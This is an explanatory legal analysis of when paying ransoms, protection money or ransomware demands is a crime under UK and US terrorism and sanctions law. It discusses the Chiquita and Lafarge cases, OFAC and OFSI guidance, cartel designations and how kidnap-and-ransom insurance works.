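The legal position depends on what the charity knows about kidnapping in the area. If local police and other charities all say that gangs carried out the last ten kidnappings on that road, a reasonable person might not suspect a link to terrorism, and the charity could probably pay lawfully. If the proscribed organisation carried out five of the ten, a reasonable person surely would suspect that the money may go to it. The Act sets no percentage, so in a case between these two, the charity risks a jury later deciding that it had reason to suspect. The charity would be wise to write down what it knew and when, since a court would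 consider that evidence.

A week later, an intermediary tells the charity that the kidnappers are a gang that gives the proscribed organisation a share of every ransom in return for safe passage. Although the kidnappers still want only money, paying them is now probably a crime, because part of the payment may benefit a proscribed organisation. The charity might doubt the intermediary, who could be repeating a rumour. But if its staff suspect that the story is true, they must tell the police and get consent before paying.

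Then the kidnappers send a video of the nurse in front of the proscribed organisation's flag. The charity asks the NCA for consent on a Friday, and the kidnappers set a deadline of Sunday. The NCA refuses. The charity may still want to keep the kidnappers talking, but GISF, a security forum for aid organisations, has reported that charities are unsure what dialogue counter-terrorism law permits. Asking for proof that the nurse is alive does not provide anyone with money, but agreeing a price comes much closer to an arrangement under section 17.

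If the charity pays anyway, it may be prosecuted. Prosecutors must decide that they have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and that a trial is in the public interest. For an offence committed overseas, they also need the Attorney General's consent. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Humanitarian, Development and Peacebuilding Work Overseas* lists considerations that might help the charity, such as the difficulty of working where a proscribed organisation is in control and the safeguards the charity had in place. It adds that the service has never prosecuted an international charity, or anyone working for one, for terrorism offences connected with such work. That record is only mildly reassuring because it covers aid work in general, and a charity that paid after an express refusal would be in a much worse position than one whose supplies went astray. The guidance also rules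 out any binding promise not to prosecute. According to Chatham House (2017), two parliamentary committees recommended exploring exceptions for humanitarian work, but ministers refused because they thought people would exploit them.

Suppose the flag was a bluff, and the gang had borrowed the organisation's name to frighten the charity into paying more. If the charity discovers this before it pays, it may no longer have reasonable cause to suspect a terrorist use, although it would need a good reason to discount the story about safe passage. If it discovers the bluff only after paying, it has still committed the offence, even if terrorists receive none of the money. Conversely, a charity that had every reason to think it was paying an ordinary gang has committed no offence under section 15(3), even if the money is later used for terrorism.

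## How does US law treat families and companies that pay terrorists under threat?

If the charity with the kidnapped nurse were American, prosecutors would have to prove what its staff actually knew about the kidnappers. Section 2339B of title 18 of the US Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, makes it a crime to knowingly provide material support, which includes money, to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has formally designated as a terrorist organisation. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

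To be guilty, the payer must know either that the United States has designated the group as a terrorist organization or that the group engages in terrorism. Someone who has never heard of the US list but knows that a group bombs markets therefore knows enough to be guilty. A charity that paid unidentified gunmen probably would not be guilty if it had good reason to suspect they were terrorists but did not know, although the same payment could be a crime in the UK. But deliberate ignorance offers little protection. In Diaz Reus' *Mexican Cartels Designated as Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (2026), a lawyer warns that a company that ignores evident signs of a link to a terrorist group cannot defend itself by saying it did not know.

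### Why a frightened payer can still be guilty

The offence in Section 2339B does not depend on why someone paid. Congress passed the law in 1996, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, traces it to a concern that a dollar given to a group's clinic frees another dollar for its weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors need not show that the defendant wanted to further terrorism. Money from a terrified parent is as useful to the group as a supporter's donation. The law also sets no minimum amount, according to the magazine Americas Quarterly. A threat can even make the offence easier to prove, because a group that wants people to fear it will usually tell them who it is.

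That leaves the defence of duress, which federal courts define narrowly. Defendants generally have to show that they faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury, had not recklessly put themselves in that position, and had no reasonable legal alternative. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a firearms case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant had to prove duress.

A parent whose child is a hostage could show a threat of death, at least in a court that accepts threats to relatives. It is harder to show that the threat was immediate, because kidnappers may hold a captive for a year while they negotiate. Prosecutors could also argue that the parent should have gone to the FBI, though that is a poor alternative if the FBI cannot reach the hostage. When the US government reviewed its hostage policy in 2015, it had never prosecuted a family for paying, so no court had needed to rule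 on these questions.

### The 2015 promise to families

Islamic State murdered several American hostages in 2014. Some hostages' families said the government had threatened to prosecute them if they paid a ransom. On 24 June 2015 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 30 (PPD-30), which the White House's *Fact Sheet U.S. Government Hostage Policy* (2015) summarises. The government would still make no concessions of its own, in order to deny hostage-takers the "benefits of ransom, prisoner-releases, policy changes or other acts ...", as The Daily Signal's *Does Obama's New Hostage Policy Allow Negotiations With Terrorists?* quotes the directive. But officials could talk to hostage-takers and help families do so.

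The Justice Department issued its own statement the same day. WGBH's *U.S. Clarifies Hostage Policy, Saying It Won't Prosecute Families Over Ransom* (2015) reported that the department did not intend to "add to families' pain" by "suggesting that they could face criminal prosecution". The department also said it had never used the material-support statute against a hostage's family or friends for paying a ransom.

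Neither document changed the law. A presidential directive instructs officials, and a later president can revoke it. PPD-30 revoked a directive from 2002, according to the text released by the White House. The first Trump administration kept PPD-30 and cited it in a memorandum on gathering intelligence about hostages. Only Congress can amend section 2339B, and The Daily Signal pointed out that PPD-30 did not address how that section applies to families.

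The department's statement is weaker still. In it, the department promised not to threaten families with prosecution, which falls short of promising not to prosecute them. Federal prosecutors have at least eight years to bring a material-support charge, so a family that pays under one president could face charges under another. In practice the risk is small, because few prosecutors would want to try a hostage's mother before a jury. Employers, insurers and professional negotiators have less reason for confidence, because the statement mentioned only family and friends.

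International law is no stricter with families. In *Resolution 2133* (2014), the UN Security Council called on states to prevent terrorists from benefiting, directly or indirectly, from ransoms and to secure the safe release of hostages. The resolution gives no guidance for cases where a ransom is the only way to free them. The Council also asked states to encourage companies to follow good practice for responding to terrorist kidnappings without paying, according to UN News' *Security Council urges cooperation to tackle kidnapping for ransom by terrorists* (2014).

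The Security Council uses "calls upon" to urge states to act and normally uses "decides" to bind them. The earlier Resolution 1373, from 2001, does require states to suppress terrorist financing, but Resolution 2133 contains no instruction to prosecute people who pay ransoms.

### Chiquita

In 1997 Carlos Castaño, the leader of a Colombian right-wing paramilitary group called the AUC, met the general manager of Banadex, a subsidiary of the American banana company Chiquita. He told Banadex to start paying and implied that its staff and property would otherwise be harmed. Chiquita made more than 100 payments over the next six years, totaling over $1.7 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments* (2007). It made fifty of those payments, worth over $825,000, after the United States designated the AUC a foreign terrorist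 organization in September 2001.

The US Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2007) describes how Chiquita paid the AUC. The AUC charged according to how many bananas Chiquita produced. Chiquita paid through front companies and recorded the money as "security payments", although it received no guards, patrols or fences in return. In September 2000 an in-house lawyer told the board's audit committee that the payments were extortion. One director responded by asking, "Can we reduce [the] amount per box?"

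In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying. Their notes include the warning that a "duress defense can wear out through repetition". Chiquita reported itself to the Justice Department that April, and officials replied that the payments were illegal. They also said this was not "true duress", because Banadex could legally leave Colombia. Chiquita made another twenty payments before a new chief executive, Fernando Aguirre, ended them in early 2004. It sold Banadex that June.

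In 2007 Chiquita pleaded guilty to dealing with a "specially designated global terrorist", which is a sanctions offence and not a violation of section 2339B. It agreed to a $25 million fine and five years' probation. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Chiquita execs won't be charged* reported that the Justice Department decided not to prosecute ten executives involved in the payments.

Prosecutors called Chiquita's motives irrelevant to its guilt, but they cited its profits as evidence that it had made a business decision to stay in Colombia. The company earned up to $49.4 million from Colombian bananas between the AUC's designation in September 2001 and January 2004. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007) put the maximum fine at twice that gain, or $98.8 million. Chiquita paid a fine of about half its profit. On those figures, it still made more by staying and paying the AUC than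 it would have made by leaving when the group was designated.

Chiquita maintained that it had paid to protect its workers. In its memorandum, the US Department of Justice asked how the money protected workers when they were at home, or protected their families, and why the company waited years to tell the authorities. It also asked whether Chiquita would have stayed in Colombia indefinitely, profitable or not, just to keep paying. These questions give good reason to doubt that safety was the company's only motive, but they do not prove that the danger was unreal.

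Because Chiquita pleaded guilty, no criminal court tested its claim of duress. The argument that it could have left Colombia is also incomplete, because selling a large farming business takes months. The AUC could still have attacked its staff during that time, and most of the workers would have remained in Colombia after the sale. A company that paid for a few months while it arranged to leave would have a stronger claim of duress. The prosecutors seem to have recognised this, since they stressed that Chiquita had not made just "one or two payments while deciding on a course of action".

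The guilty plea also exposed Chiquita to lawsuits from relatives of people the AUC had killed. In June 2024 a Florida jury, deciding claims under Colombian law, awarded $38.3 million to eight plaintiffs. It found that Chiquita had knowingly given the AUC substantial assistance and had failed to act as a reasonable businessperson would, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chiquita Liable for Financing Colombian Paramilitary Death Squads*. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein reported in *Chiquita Liable for Colombia Murders* that the jury was not persuaded that the company had no viable alternative.

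The trial judge upheld the verdict, but when a federal appeals court heard the case on 30 January 2026, two of the judges questioned whether the jury had received the right instructions on the legal test for whether Chiquita's money had caused the killings. Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026) describes a reversal as entirely possible. A reversal over causation would not mean that extortion excused the payments.

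### Lafarge

The French cement company Lafarge kept running its plant at Jalabiya, in northern Syria, after other French companies left the country in 2012. It evacuated its foreign staff and left Syrian employees to operate the plant during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it used intermediaries to negotiate payments to Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, both designated terrorist groups.

In October 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support. It was the US Justice Department's first prosecution of a company for that offence, according to the department's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*. The companies agreed to $778 million in fines and forfeiture, about 130 times the $5.9 million that prosecutors said the two groups had received.

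Lafarge had a weaker claim than Chiquita to be a victim, because it had sought commercial favours from the people it was paying. Michigan Public (2022) reported that, according to American court papers, Lafarge paid to protect its employees, keep its plant open and gain an advantage over competitors. It had agreed to share revenue with Islamic State, and a prosecutor quoted in Global Construction Review's *Lafarge pays out $778m after supporting terrorists in Syria* said that in return the company wanted the group's help to hurt rival cement sellers.

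A Paris court tried Lafarge and several of its former executives in late 2025 and convicted them on 13 April 2026. It found that the company had paid nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups. The defendants said they were victims of extortion, but the court held that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant when it learned of the groups' demands (*Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge*, 2026). The presiding judge, Isabelle Prévost-Desprez, said the company had received benefits in return, including cleared roads, passes for its trucks and staff, and less competition from Turkish cement.

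Syrian employees told the court about snipers, checkpoints and kidnappings on the way to work, and said the company had threatened to fire them if they did not come in. The judge concluded that their safety had been a pretext. The employees' testimony is stronger evidence than the Chiquita prosecutors had, because it came from the people the payments had supposedly protected.

The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the most that French law allowed but only about a fifth of what it had paid the groups. It imposed another €4.57 million for breaching sanctions, which Lafarge must pay jointly with four former executives. A large company could absorb these sums, but prison is a serious penalty for its managers. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received a six-year sentence and went straight to jail. The court also gave sentences of eighteen months to seven years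 to intermediaries and security officers who had helped with the payments.

The French convictions are not final, because Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). A French appeal court can reconsider the facts as well as the law.

### When a company cannot simply leave

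The claim of extortion failed in both cases largely because each company could have stopped doing business in the area. Profit was not an element of the offence, but prosecutors could use it to explain why the company had stayed.

Suppose a designated group kidnaps an American mining company's engineer and threatens to kill her within two days. If the company paid the ransom, its claim of duress would be much stronger than Chiquita's, because closing the mine would not free her, the company would earn nothing from the payment, and it may have no other way to save her life. Prosecutors could still ask why it had sent her there and whether it had called the FBI. The claim would be weaker if the company reopened the mine and paid again the following year. The Justice Department's statement about families does not cover employers, so the company would have to rely on the duress defence and prove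 it.

### Protection money after the cartel designations

Many businesses in Mexico pay criminal groups a regular charge known as *derecho de piso*, roughly a fee for permission to operate. On 20 February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. By mid-July 2026 it had designated twenty criminal groups in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Where FTO-Designated Cartels Operate* (2026). A company that pays any of these groups may now be giving material support to terrorists, even if the group wants only money.

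American companies were already barred from paying most of these groups before the designations, because seven of the original eight were under sanctions, as Mondaq's *Escalation Against Cartels* notes. The designations added an offence with a maximum sentence of twenty years and extended the risk to businesses outside the United States. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains that section 2339B applies to anyone found in or brought to the United States, even if the payment took place abroad. Americans injured by a designated group can also sue companies that supported it, as the security consultancy Crisis24 warns.

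Suppose an American-owned avocado packer in Michoacán pays a cartel $500 a month to leave its trucks alone. The collectors say which cartel they represent, so the packer knows who is getting the money. The amount is small, but the offence has no minimum. The packer would still face legal risk if it instead hired a haulage firm that it knew passed part of its fee to the cartel. In the words of Chiquita's lawyers, you "cannot do indirectly what you cannot do directly". Diaz Reus lists ransoms and "passage fees" among the payments that could create liability, and cites Chiquita as a warning that being extorted is no defence.

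The packer would find little official help. Just after the first designations, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke observed that the government had published little guidance on complying with the criminal statute, and more on complying with sanctions. A company can still report the demand to American authorities, but Chiquita's case shows that reporting does not make later payments lawful.

So far, the published prosecutions have mostly concerned people accused of working with the cartels. In May 2025 prosecutors unsealed a material-support indictment against María del Rosario Navarro-Sánchez, a Mexican national accused of helping the Jalisco cartel traffic guns, drugs, cash and people, according to Control Risks' *A year after designation of cartels as terrorists*. In October 2026 a grand jury indicted an engineer for allegedly building a drug tunnel under the border for the same cartel,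 according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Engineer of CJNG Cartel's Cross-Border Tunnel Indicted for Providing Material Support* (2026).

Miller & Chevalier counted at least 56 criminal cases involving alleged material support by July 2026, but described none against a business for paying protection money. Prosecutors may be choosing not to charge extortion victims, but it is too early to tell because these cases can take years. Chiquita pleaded guilty three years after its last payment, and Lafarge eight years after the period covered by its plea.

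A multinational that pays a cartel every month to keep a profitable factory open is in much the same position as Chiquita, but a shopkeeper in a town where the cartel controls the police has a much better case for duress. Leaving would mean abandoning a home as well as a business, and reporting the demand might get the shopkeeper killed. Section 2339B still has no exemption for small businesses, so a shopkeeper who later visited relatives in Texas would be relying on an American prosecutor to take those circumstances into account.

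## How do sanctions make a ransomware payment illegal?

Chiquita pleaded guilty to a sanctions offence, and sanctions are also the main legal obstacle to paying ransomware attackers. A government that imposes sanctions publishes a list of people and organisations and forbids anyone under its jurisdiction to give them money. A firm that pays a listed attacker breaks sanctions law, even if it doesn't know the attacker is listed. Another firm could pay the same amount to an unlisted attacker who used the same software without breaking that law. Some American states also bar public bodies from paying any ransomware attacker, listed or not.

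### The American rules

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main American sanctions list. It added the developer of the Cryptolocker ransomware in 2016, and North Korea's Lazarus Group and the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, directly or indirectly, or send money to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

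OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains how these rules apply to ransoms. It replaced an advisory from October 2020. *Commentary on U.S. Sanctions-Related Risks for Ransomware Payments* (2024), from the American legal research institute The Sedona Conference, still treated it as OFAC's current guidance. The prohibitions come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Trading with the Enemy Act, and the orders and regulations made under them. The advisory itself does not have the force of law.

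The advisory's most important warning is that civil liability is strict, meaning OFAC may penalize someone who "did not know or have reason to know" that the payment was prohibited. In 2021 the maximum penalty was $311,562 or twice the payment, whichever was greater, so a firm that paid a $2 million ransom risked a fine of up to $4 million. A criminal conviction is harder to obtain because prosecutors must prove a wilful violation.

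OFAC repeats its 2020 warning that the rules also apply to facilitators. An American negotiator may not make a payment for a foreign client if making the same payment for an American client would be illegal. The foreign client is also at risk, because causing an American to break sanctions is illegal. A German manufacturer that hires a negotiator in New York therefore has to consider American law as well as German and EU law.

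OFAC lists several steps that would reduce the penalty for a prohibited payment, though none of them makes the payment lawful. One is good security before the attack, such as offline backups, staff training and an incident response plan. Another is a prompt and complete report to law enforcement, which OFAC will treat as a voluntary disclosure of the violation. OFAC also gives credit for continued cooperation, including handing over the ransom demand and payment instructions. A victim that has done all this is more likely to receive a private letter than a public fine. According to Freshfields' *OFAC’s Updated Sanctions and Ransomware Advisory Raises the Standard of Care* (2021), the 2021 advisory is stricter than its predecessor about the risks of paying and more explicit about the credit for reporting.

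Only a licence from OFAC would make it legal to pay a recipient under sanctions, and OFAC reviews applications for ransomware payments with a "presumption of denial". Even without that presumption, a licence would be of little use in an emergency. The Sedona Conference says that OFAC may take several months to several years to answer, and that it appears to have granted very few licences for ransomware payments, if any. A victim also needs a licence only if the recipient is under sanctions, and the victim usually cannot find out whether it is.

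The Sedona Conference disputes OFAC's account of strict liability. The Trading with the Enemy Act prohibits trade with an enemy only if the trader has "knowledge or reasonable cause to believe" that the other party is one. The emergency powers statute penalises violations of particular orders and regulations, only some of which require knowledge. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a victim could argue the point. But the Sedona Conference accepts that many of the orders contain no knowledge requirement, and in its method for assessing risk it assumes that OFAC would seek to impose strict liability. A firm deciding whether to pay would be unwise to rely on winning that argument.

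### The British rules

The UK's *Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* prohibit making funds available, directly or indirectly, to a designated person, meaning someone on the UK sanctions list. *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024, updated January 2026), from the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces financial sanctions, confirms that the ban includes cryptocurrency. It also covers payments to companies that a designated person owns or controls, even if the list does not name those companies. The rules apply to everyone in the UK and to British people and companies anywhere in the world.

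Before 15 June 2022, OFSI could fine a payer only if it showed that the payer knew of the breach or had reasonable cause to suspect it. It no longer has to show either. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) illustrates the change with a tech company that OFSI fined in March 2026 over two payments to the same entity, even though it found no evidence of intent. Earlier payments to that entity were not breaches because they predated the new rule. The repeated payments look more like ordinary business than ransoms, but the same rule would apply to a ransom.

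The maximum civil penalty is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. A small firm that paid a £200,000 ransom could in theory be fined five times that amount.

The criminal offence still requires that the payer knew of the breach or had reasonable cause to suspect it, as Allen & Overy's *Mistaken breach of UK financial sanctions* explains. Reasonable cause to suspect is an objective test, like the one used to convict Jack Letts's parents of funding terrorism. A firm with no reason to suspect that its attacker was a designated person can therefore be fined but not convicted. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, according to OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*

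In Britain, OFSI says it will generally treat reporting the attack and promptly disclosing the payment as mitigating factors. In its guidance, it also says the National Crime Agency is "very unlikely" to investigate a victim or facilitator who has done both. But this is the agency's practice rather than a legal protection, so the agency could change it, and prosecutors make their own decisions. OFSI can also license payments, but only on grounds set out in the regulations, and it says ransomware payments are unlikely to qualify. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a licensing decision typically takes weeks or months, whereas a ransomware deadline may be a few days away.

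### Who is behind the wallet?

A ransomware victim may have only a nickname and a cryptocurrency wallet address to check against a sanctions list, whereas a bank checking a customer normally has a name, an address and a date of birth. OFAC has listed some wallets, including two that handled the proceeds of the SamSam ransomware. But most attackers create a new wallet for each attack, and The Sedona Conference calls checking wallets against the list "a largely feckless process".

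Knowing the gang's name may not be enough to tell whether a payment is legal either. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together 35 specialists, including negotiators, lawyers, police and officials. *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, by MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, reports their discussion. The British cyber list mostly names individuals, while a ransom is often shared between the affiliate who carried out the attack and the operator who supplied the software. One participant described a payment of which the affiliate received 80% and the operator 20%. If the operator is a designated person and the affiliate is not, the operator's 20% is still enough for a breach.

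The British and American governments could make the rule clearer by adding each type of ransomware to their sanctions lists, which would make it illegal to pay to unlock files encrypted by any of them. Participants in the RUSI workshop said officials had avoided this partly because it would leave those victims with no lawful way to pay. Victims can therefore still pay lawfully in some cases, but they are unsure which.

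Gangs have learned to exploit that uncertainty by looking less like sanctioned people. After OFAC listed Evil Corp in 2019, its members stopped running attacks under their own brand and became affiliates of other ransomware services. Another gang, Conti, disbanded in May 2022, and its members reportedly moved to new kinds of ransomware, according to LexBlog. Gangs evidently care about sanctions. The Sedona Conference describes one that announced it was moving its servers to Iran. At least one response company immediately stopped paying it, and the gang publicly backed away from the plan.

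Specialists can still look for clues to who the attackers are by comparing the ransom note with notes from earlier attacks, examining the software, tracing the internet addresses the attackers used, and studying how they write in negotiations. A match with past attacks may point to a particular group, but criminals buy and copy each other's tools. One participant in the RUSI workshop said the final judgement felt like "rolling the dice". Some response companies ask the attackers to identify themselves, though an attacker under sanctions has a reason to lie.

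The police may know more. Debevoise's *Improved cybersecurity can mitigate sanctions* (2021) says that the FBI may be able to tell a victim which group is behind an attack and whether it has links to a sanctioned person. But it has no duty to answer before the attackers' deadline, and a firm conclusion may take investigators months or years. (If the attacker were autonomous software, there might be no person to find.)

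### Forty-eight hours to decide

Suppose a furniture maker in Leeds finds its order system locked one Tuesday. The attackers, who use a name nobody recognises, demand $2 million in bitcoin by Thursday morning. The firm's insurer recommends an American negotiator, so both British and American sanctions apply.

The firm reports the attack through the British government's online portal and to the FBI, which takes little effort and would count in its favour later. It also warns the insurer and the negotiator that it may want to pay, because they must make their own sanctions checks. Its engineers find that the attackers have destroyed the backups.

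By Wednesday morning, analysts have compared the ransom note and the software with those from earlier attacks. The software resembles the tools of four groups, and a designated person used to run one of those groups. The FBI says it is looking into the matter. That afternoon, the negotiator gets the price down to $1.2 million, and only after that the attackers provide a wallet address. The wallet is new and appears on neither country's list, as the firm would expect no matter who owned it.

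The firm has no time to get a licence, so it must refuse to pay or accept the risk. Suppose it pays, and investigators later find that the designated person received 20% of the money, or $240,000. The firm has breached British sanctions, and OFSI could fine it even if better checks would have found nothing. The insurer and the negotiator may be liable too. Whether the firm has also committed a crime depends on whether a possible link to one group in four was reasonable cause to suspect a breach. A prosecutor would start with the analysts' report, which names the designated person.

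If the FBI had confirmed the link on Wednesday night, the firm would have had to refuse, even if it badly needed its files. If the evidence had matched several earlier attacks by an unlisted group, the risk would have been small. Either way, the firm should keep a record of its checks. If it pays and later learns of a link, it should tell OFSI at once.

The Sedona Conference rates the risk of an American penalty in four invented cases of its own:

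| Victim | What it learned about the attackers | Precautions and reporting | Risk of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Probably Iranian | Strong security, regular contact with the FBI | Medium to high |
| University laboratory | Almost certainly an unlisted group | Reasonable security, reported the attack | Low |
| Software developer | Probably no known group, but it skipped the wallet analysis to save money | Weak security, reported the attack | Medium |
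| Dentist's office | Said they were North Korean | Little security, told nobody | High |

The large company did nearly everything OFAC recommends, yet it faces a higher risk than the software developer, which did much less, because it found strong evidence against its attackers. Under strict liability, whether a payment is a breach depends on who gets the money, and not investigating doesn't change that. A victim determined to pay might still think it better not to look, and according to the commentary, some victims and their advisers do prefer not to ask. But a victim that investigates can at least decide not to pay.

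### Has anyone been punished for paying?

By October 2024 OFAC had not publicly taken action against any victim or facilitator over a ransomware payment, according to The Sedona Conference. No American court had published a decision on the question either. In Britain, OFSI said in early 2024 that it had received no reports of payments that breached the cyber sanctions, according to The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions*. The published record may be incomplete because OFAC can close a case with a private warning.

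The first known British investigations into breaches of the cyber sanctions came to light in February 2026 through a freedom of information request. The Treasury disclosed that OFSI was looking into between one and five suspected breaches, all connected with financial services firms. It had at first refused to release this information, according to Duane Morris' *United Kingdom*. Mishcon de Reya's *OFSI investigates first cyber sanctions breaches after five years of dormancy* (2026) says that OFSI had by then issued no warnings or fines in these cases and referred none for prosecution. It is not clear whether any of them involves a ransom. For comparison, OFSI recorded 394 suspected breaches of all British sanctions in a year, about five-sixths of them concerning Russia.

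American prosecutors have recently begun to look more closely at the firms that handle ransoms. Skadden's *Ransomware* (2026) reports that they charged two employees of a large negotiation company with hacking and extortion. But prosecutors accused the two of taking part in attacks, so the case provides little evidence about how risky it is to help a victim pay.

Some critics conclude from the lack of penalties that the authorities are missing breaches. A participant in the RUSI workshop had refused to make a payment because of the sanctions risk, but the client found another company that would. The participant believed that some of the money had gone to someone under sanctions. MacColl and colleagues also mention intermediaries who secretly pay the attackers and bill the victim for an "IT solution". These accounts are anecdotal, but they make it hard to believe that nobody has broken the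 rules.

The Sedona Conference is more worried that vague warnings deter victims from making lawful payments that would prevent serious harm, such as when a hospital needs its systems back. Refusing to pay can also hurt people who had no say in the decision. The commentary cites a lawsuit by patients of a Pennsylvania health network. Attackers published the patients' nude medical photographs after the network refused to pay.

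Defenders reply that sanctions can work without fines. Several participants in the RUSI workshop said that fear of a penalty made victims stop and think, and some negotiators had refused to pay groups they considered risky. The workshop also heard that payments to LockBit fell by 79% in the second half of 2024, after police took over its systems and governments sanctioned its main administrator. It is impossible to say how much of the fall the sanctions caused, because criminals also had good reason to leave a service that the police had penetrated. An official at the National Crime Agency told The Record that sanctions had also helped to create discord within gangs. This benefit comes from naming the criminals and would remain even if OFSI never fined a victim.

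The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence for either side. Judging whether sanctions deter payments would require knowing how many victims would have paid a designated person without sanctions and how many still do. Both numbers are unknown because it is hard to identify who is behind an attack. The stronger criticism is that a victim acting in good faith cannot find out in time whether its payment is lawful.

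The Sedona Conference proposes a safe harbour that would protect victims from sanctions penalties if they had adequate security before the attack and notified OFAC at least 24 hours before paying. A victim that knew or had reason to know that the recipient was under sanctions would get no protection. This would be fairer to the furniture maker than strict liability, and would give officials a chance to warn it. But it would let more money reach sanctioned criminals who hid their identities well, and so reward them for hiding.

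In 2025 the British government also committed to developing a system under which victims not covered by its proposed ban would have to tell officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that would breach sanctions. Ministers did not mention this system in the plans they announced on 3 December 2026. Martin reports that victims will have to disclose a payment only after making it, when it is too late for anyone to warn them.

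## Is kidnap-and-ransom insurance legal?

Kidnap-and-ransom insurance, which reimburses a ransom and pays for negotiators and related costs, is legal in the UK and the United States. Insurers cannot legally reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists or people under sanctions. Italy bans the insurance altogether. The usual objection is that people who expect to get their money back will pay more, which makes kidnapping more profitable. Insurers share that worry because they bear the cost, and they design their policies to keep ransoms down.

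### How the policies work

The policyholder must raise the ransom itself, because the insurer pays only after the hostage situation is over (Kilgour, 2015, *What proposed changes to counter terror laws mean for your K&R policy*). A firm that has to raise $50,000 from its own accounts can truthfully tell the kidnappers that cash is short. It also has a reason to resist a higher demand, since it can't be certain that the insurer will accept the claim. The policy repays what the firm spent, so nobody profits by making a claim. Insurers also cap the amount they will repay, and the policyholder bears anything above the cap.

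The policyholder must keep the insurance secret. According to Business Insurance's *UK terrorism bill proposes ban on insurance coverage of ransom payments* (2014), the cover becomes invalid if the policyholder reveals that a particular person has it. Kidnappers who knew the policy's payout limit could demand that amount.

After a kidnapping, the insurer supplies an experienced negotiator at no extra charge. The negotiator checks that the caller holds the hostage and that the hostage is alive, advises on what to offer, prepares the family for threats and arranges delivery of the money. The insurer relies mainly on the negotiator to control the size of the ransom, because a frightened family or employer would otherwise tend to offer too much too soon.

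Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, has studied how insurers keep ransoms from rising. She summarises her findings in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016). A quick, generous settlement frees one hostage sooner, but other kidnappers hear about the price, so later victims and their insurers pay more. She argues that a few very large ransoms set off the boom in Somali piracy. Every insurer would therefore like its competitors to bargain hard, but insurers can't enforce this by contract because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator had overpaid.

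Shortland argues that they cooperate anyway because of how Lloyd's of London is structured. Lloyd's is a marketplace where separate insurance firms, called syndicates, compete for business. About twenty syndicates sell kidnap insurance. They share information about ransoms in confidence and follow the same rules for negotiating, and Lloyd's can expel a syndicate that breaks them. Shortland says that all kidnap insurance is either written at Lloyd's or reinsured there, meaning that another insurer has passed some of its risk to Lloyd's. Insurance Journal (2014) put London's share of kidnap premiums at about half, which is compatible with her claim if foreign insurers reinsure at Lloyd's.

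Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, but she gives no comparable figure for uninsured victims, whose kidnappers also want to be paid. She also reports that most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. This is weak evidence that insurers keep ransoms down, because RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom*, by Tom Keatinge, gives the same range for most ransom demands worldwide, and most of those victims have no insurance.

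Shortland and Keatinge both compare insurers with governments, which have no obvious limit on what they can spend. Keatinge describes a case in which the Danish government reportedly helped to arrange a ransom of about €3.5 million for the hostage Daniel Rye Ottosen. But governments mostly get involved when terrorists hold the hostage, and terrorists may hold out for more no matter who negotiates. Insurers also can't bargain too hard. Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) points out that companies would have no reason to buy the insurance if tough negotiation often led to deadlock.

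### The offence for insurers

Insuring a lawful ransom is lawful in the UK, and the Court of Appeal in *Masefield* saw nothing wrong with a shipowner recovering one from its insurer. The exception is section 17A of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, headed *Insurance against payments made in response to terrorist demands*, which Parliament added in February 2015. An insurer commits the offence if three things are true:

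1. It makes a payment under an insurance contract, "or purportedly under it".
2. The payment covers money or property that someone has handed over, or will hand over, to meet a demand whose purpose is wholly or partly terrorist.
3. The insurer, or whoever approves the payment for it, knows this or has reasonable cause to suspect it.

The words "or purportedly under it" matter because kidnap policies normally exclude terrorist ransoms. Without those words, an insurer that reimbursed one could argue that it had not paid under the contract. Cooley's *Insurance Contracts and Terrorism* notes that the Act still doesn't mention goodwill payments, which an insurer makes without accepting that it owes anything.

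The mental test is the objective one that the Supreme Court applied to Jack Letts's parents, but here it applies when the insurer pays the claim, which may be months after the ransom. Suppose the charity with the kidnapped nurse is insured, has no reason to suspect terrorism, and lawfully pays $40,000 for her release. Before the insurer settles the claim, the police report that the kidnappers belonged to a proscribed organisation. The charity has committed no offence, but the insurer would commit one by reimbursing it, so the charity may have to bear the loss. Simmons & Simmons' *The legality of cyber extortion payments* (2018) gives the same warning about ransomware claims.

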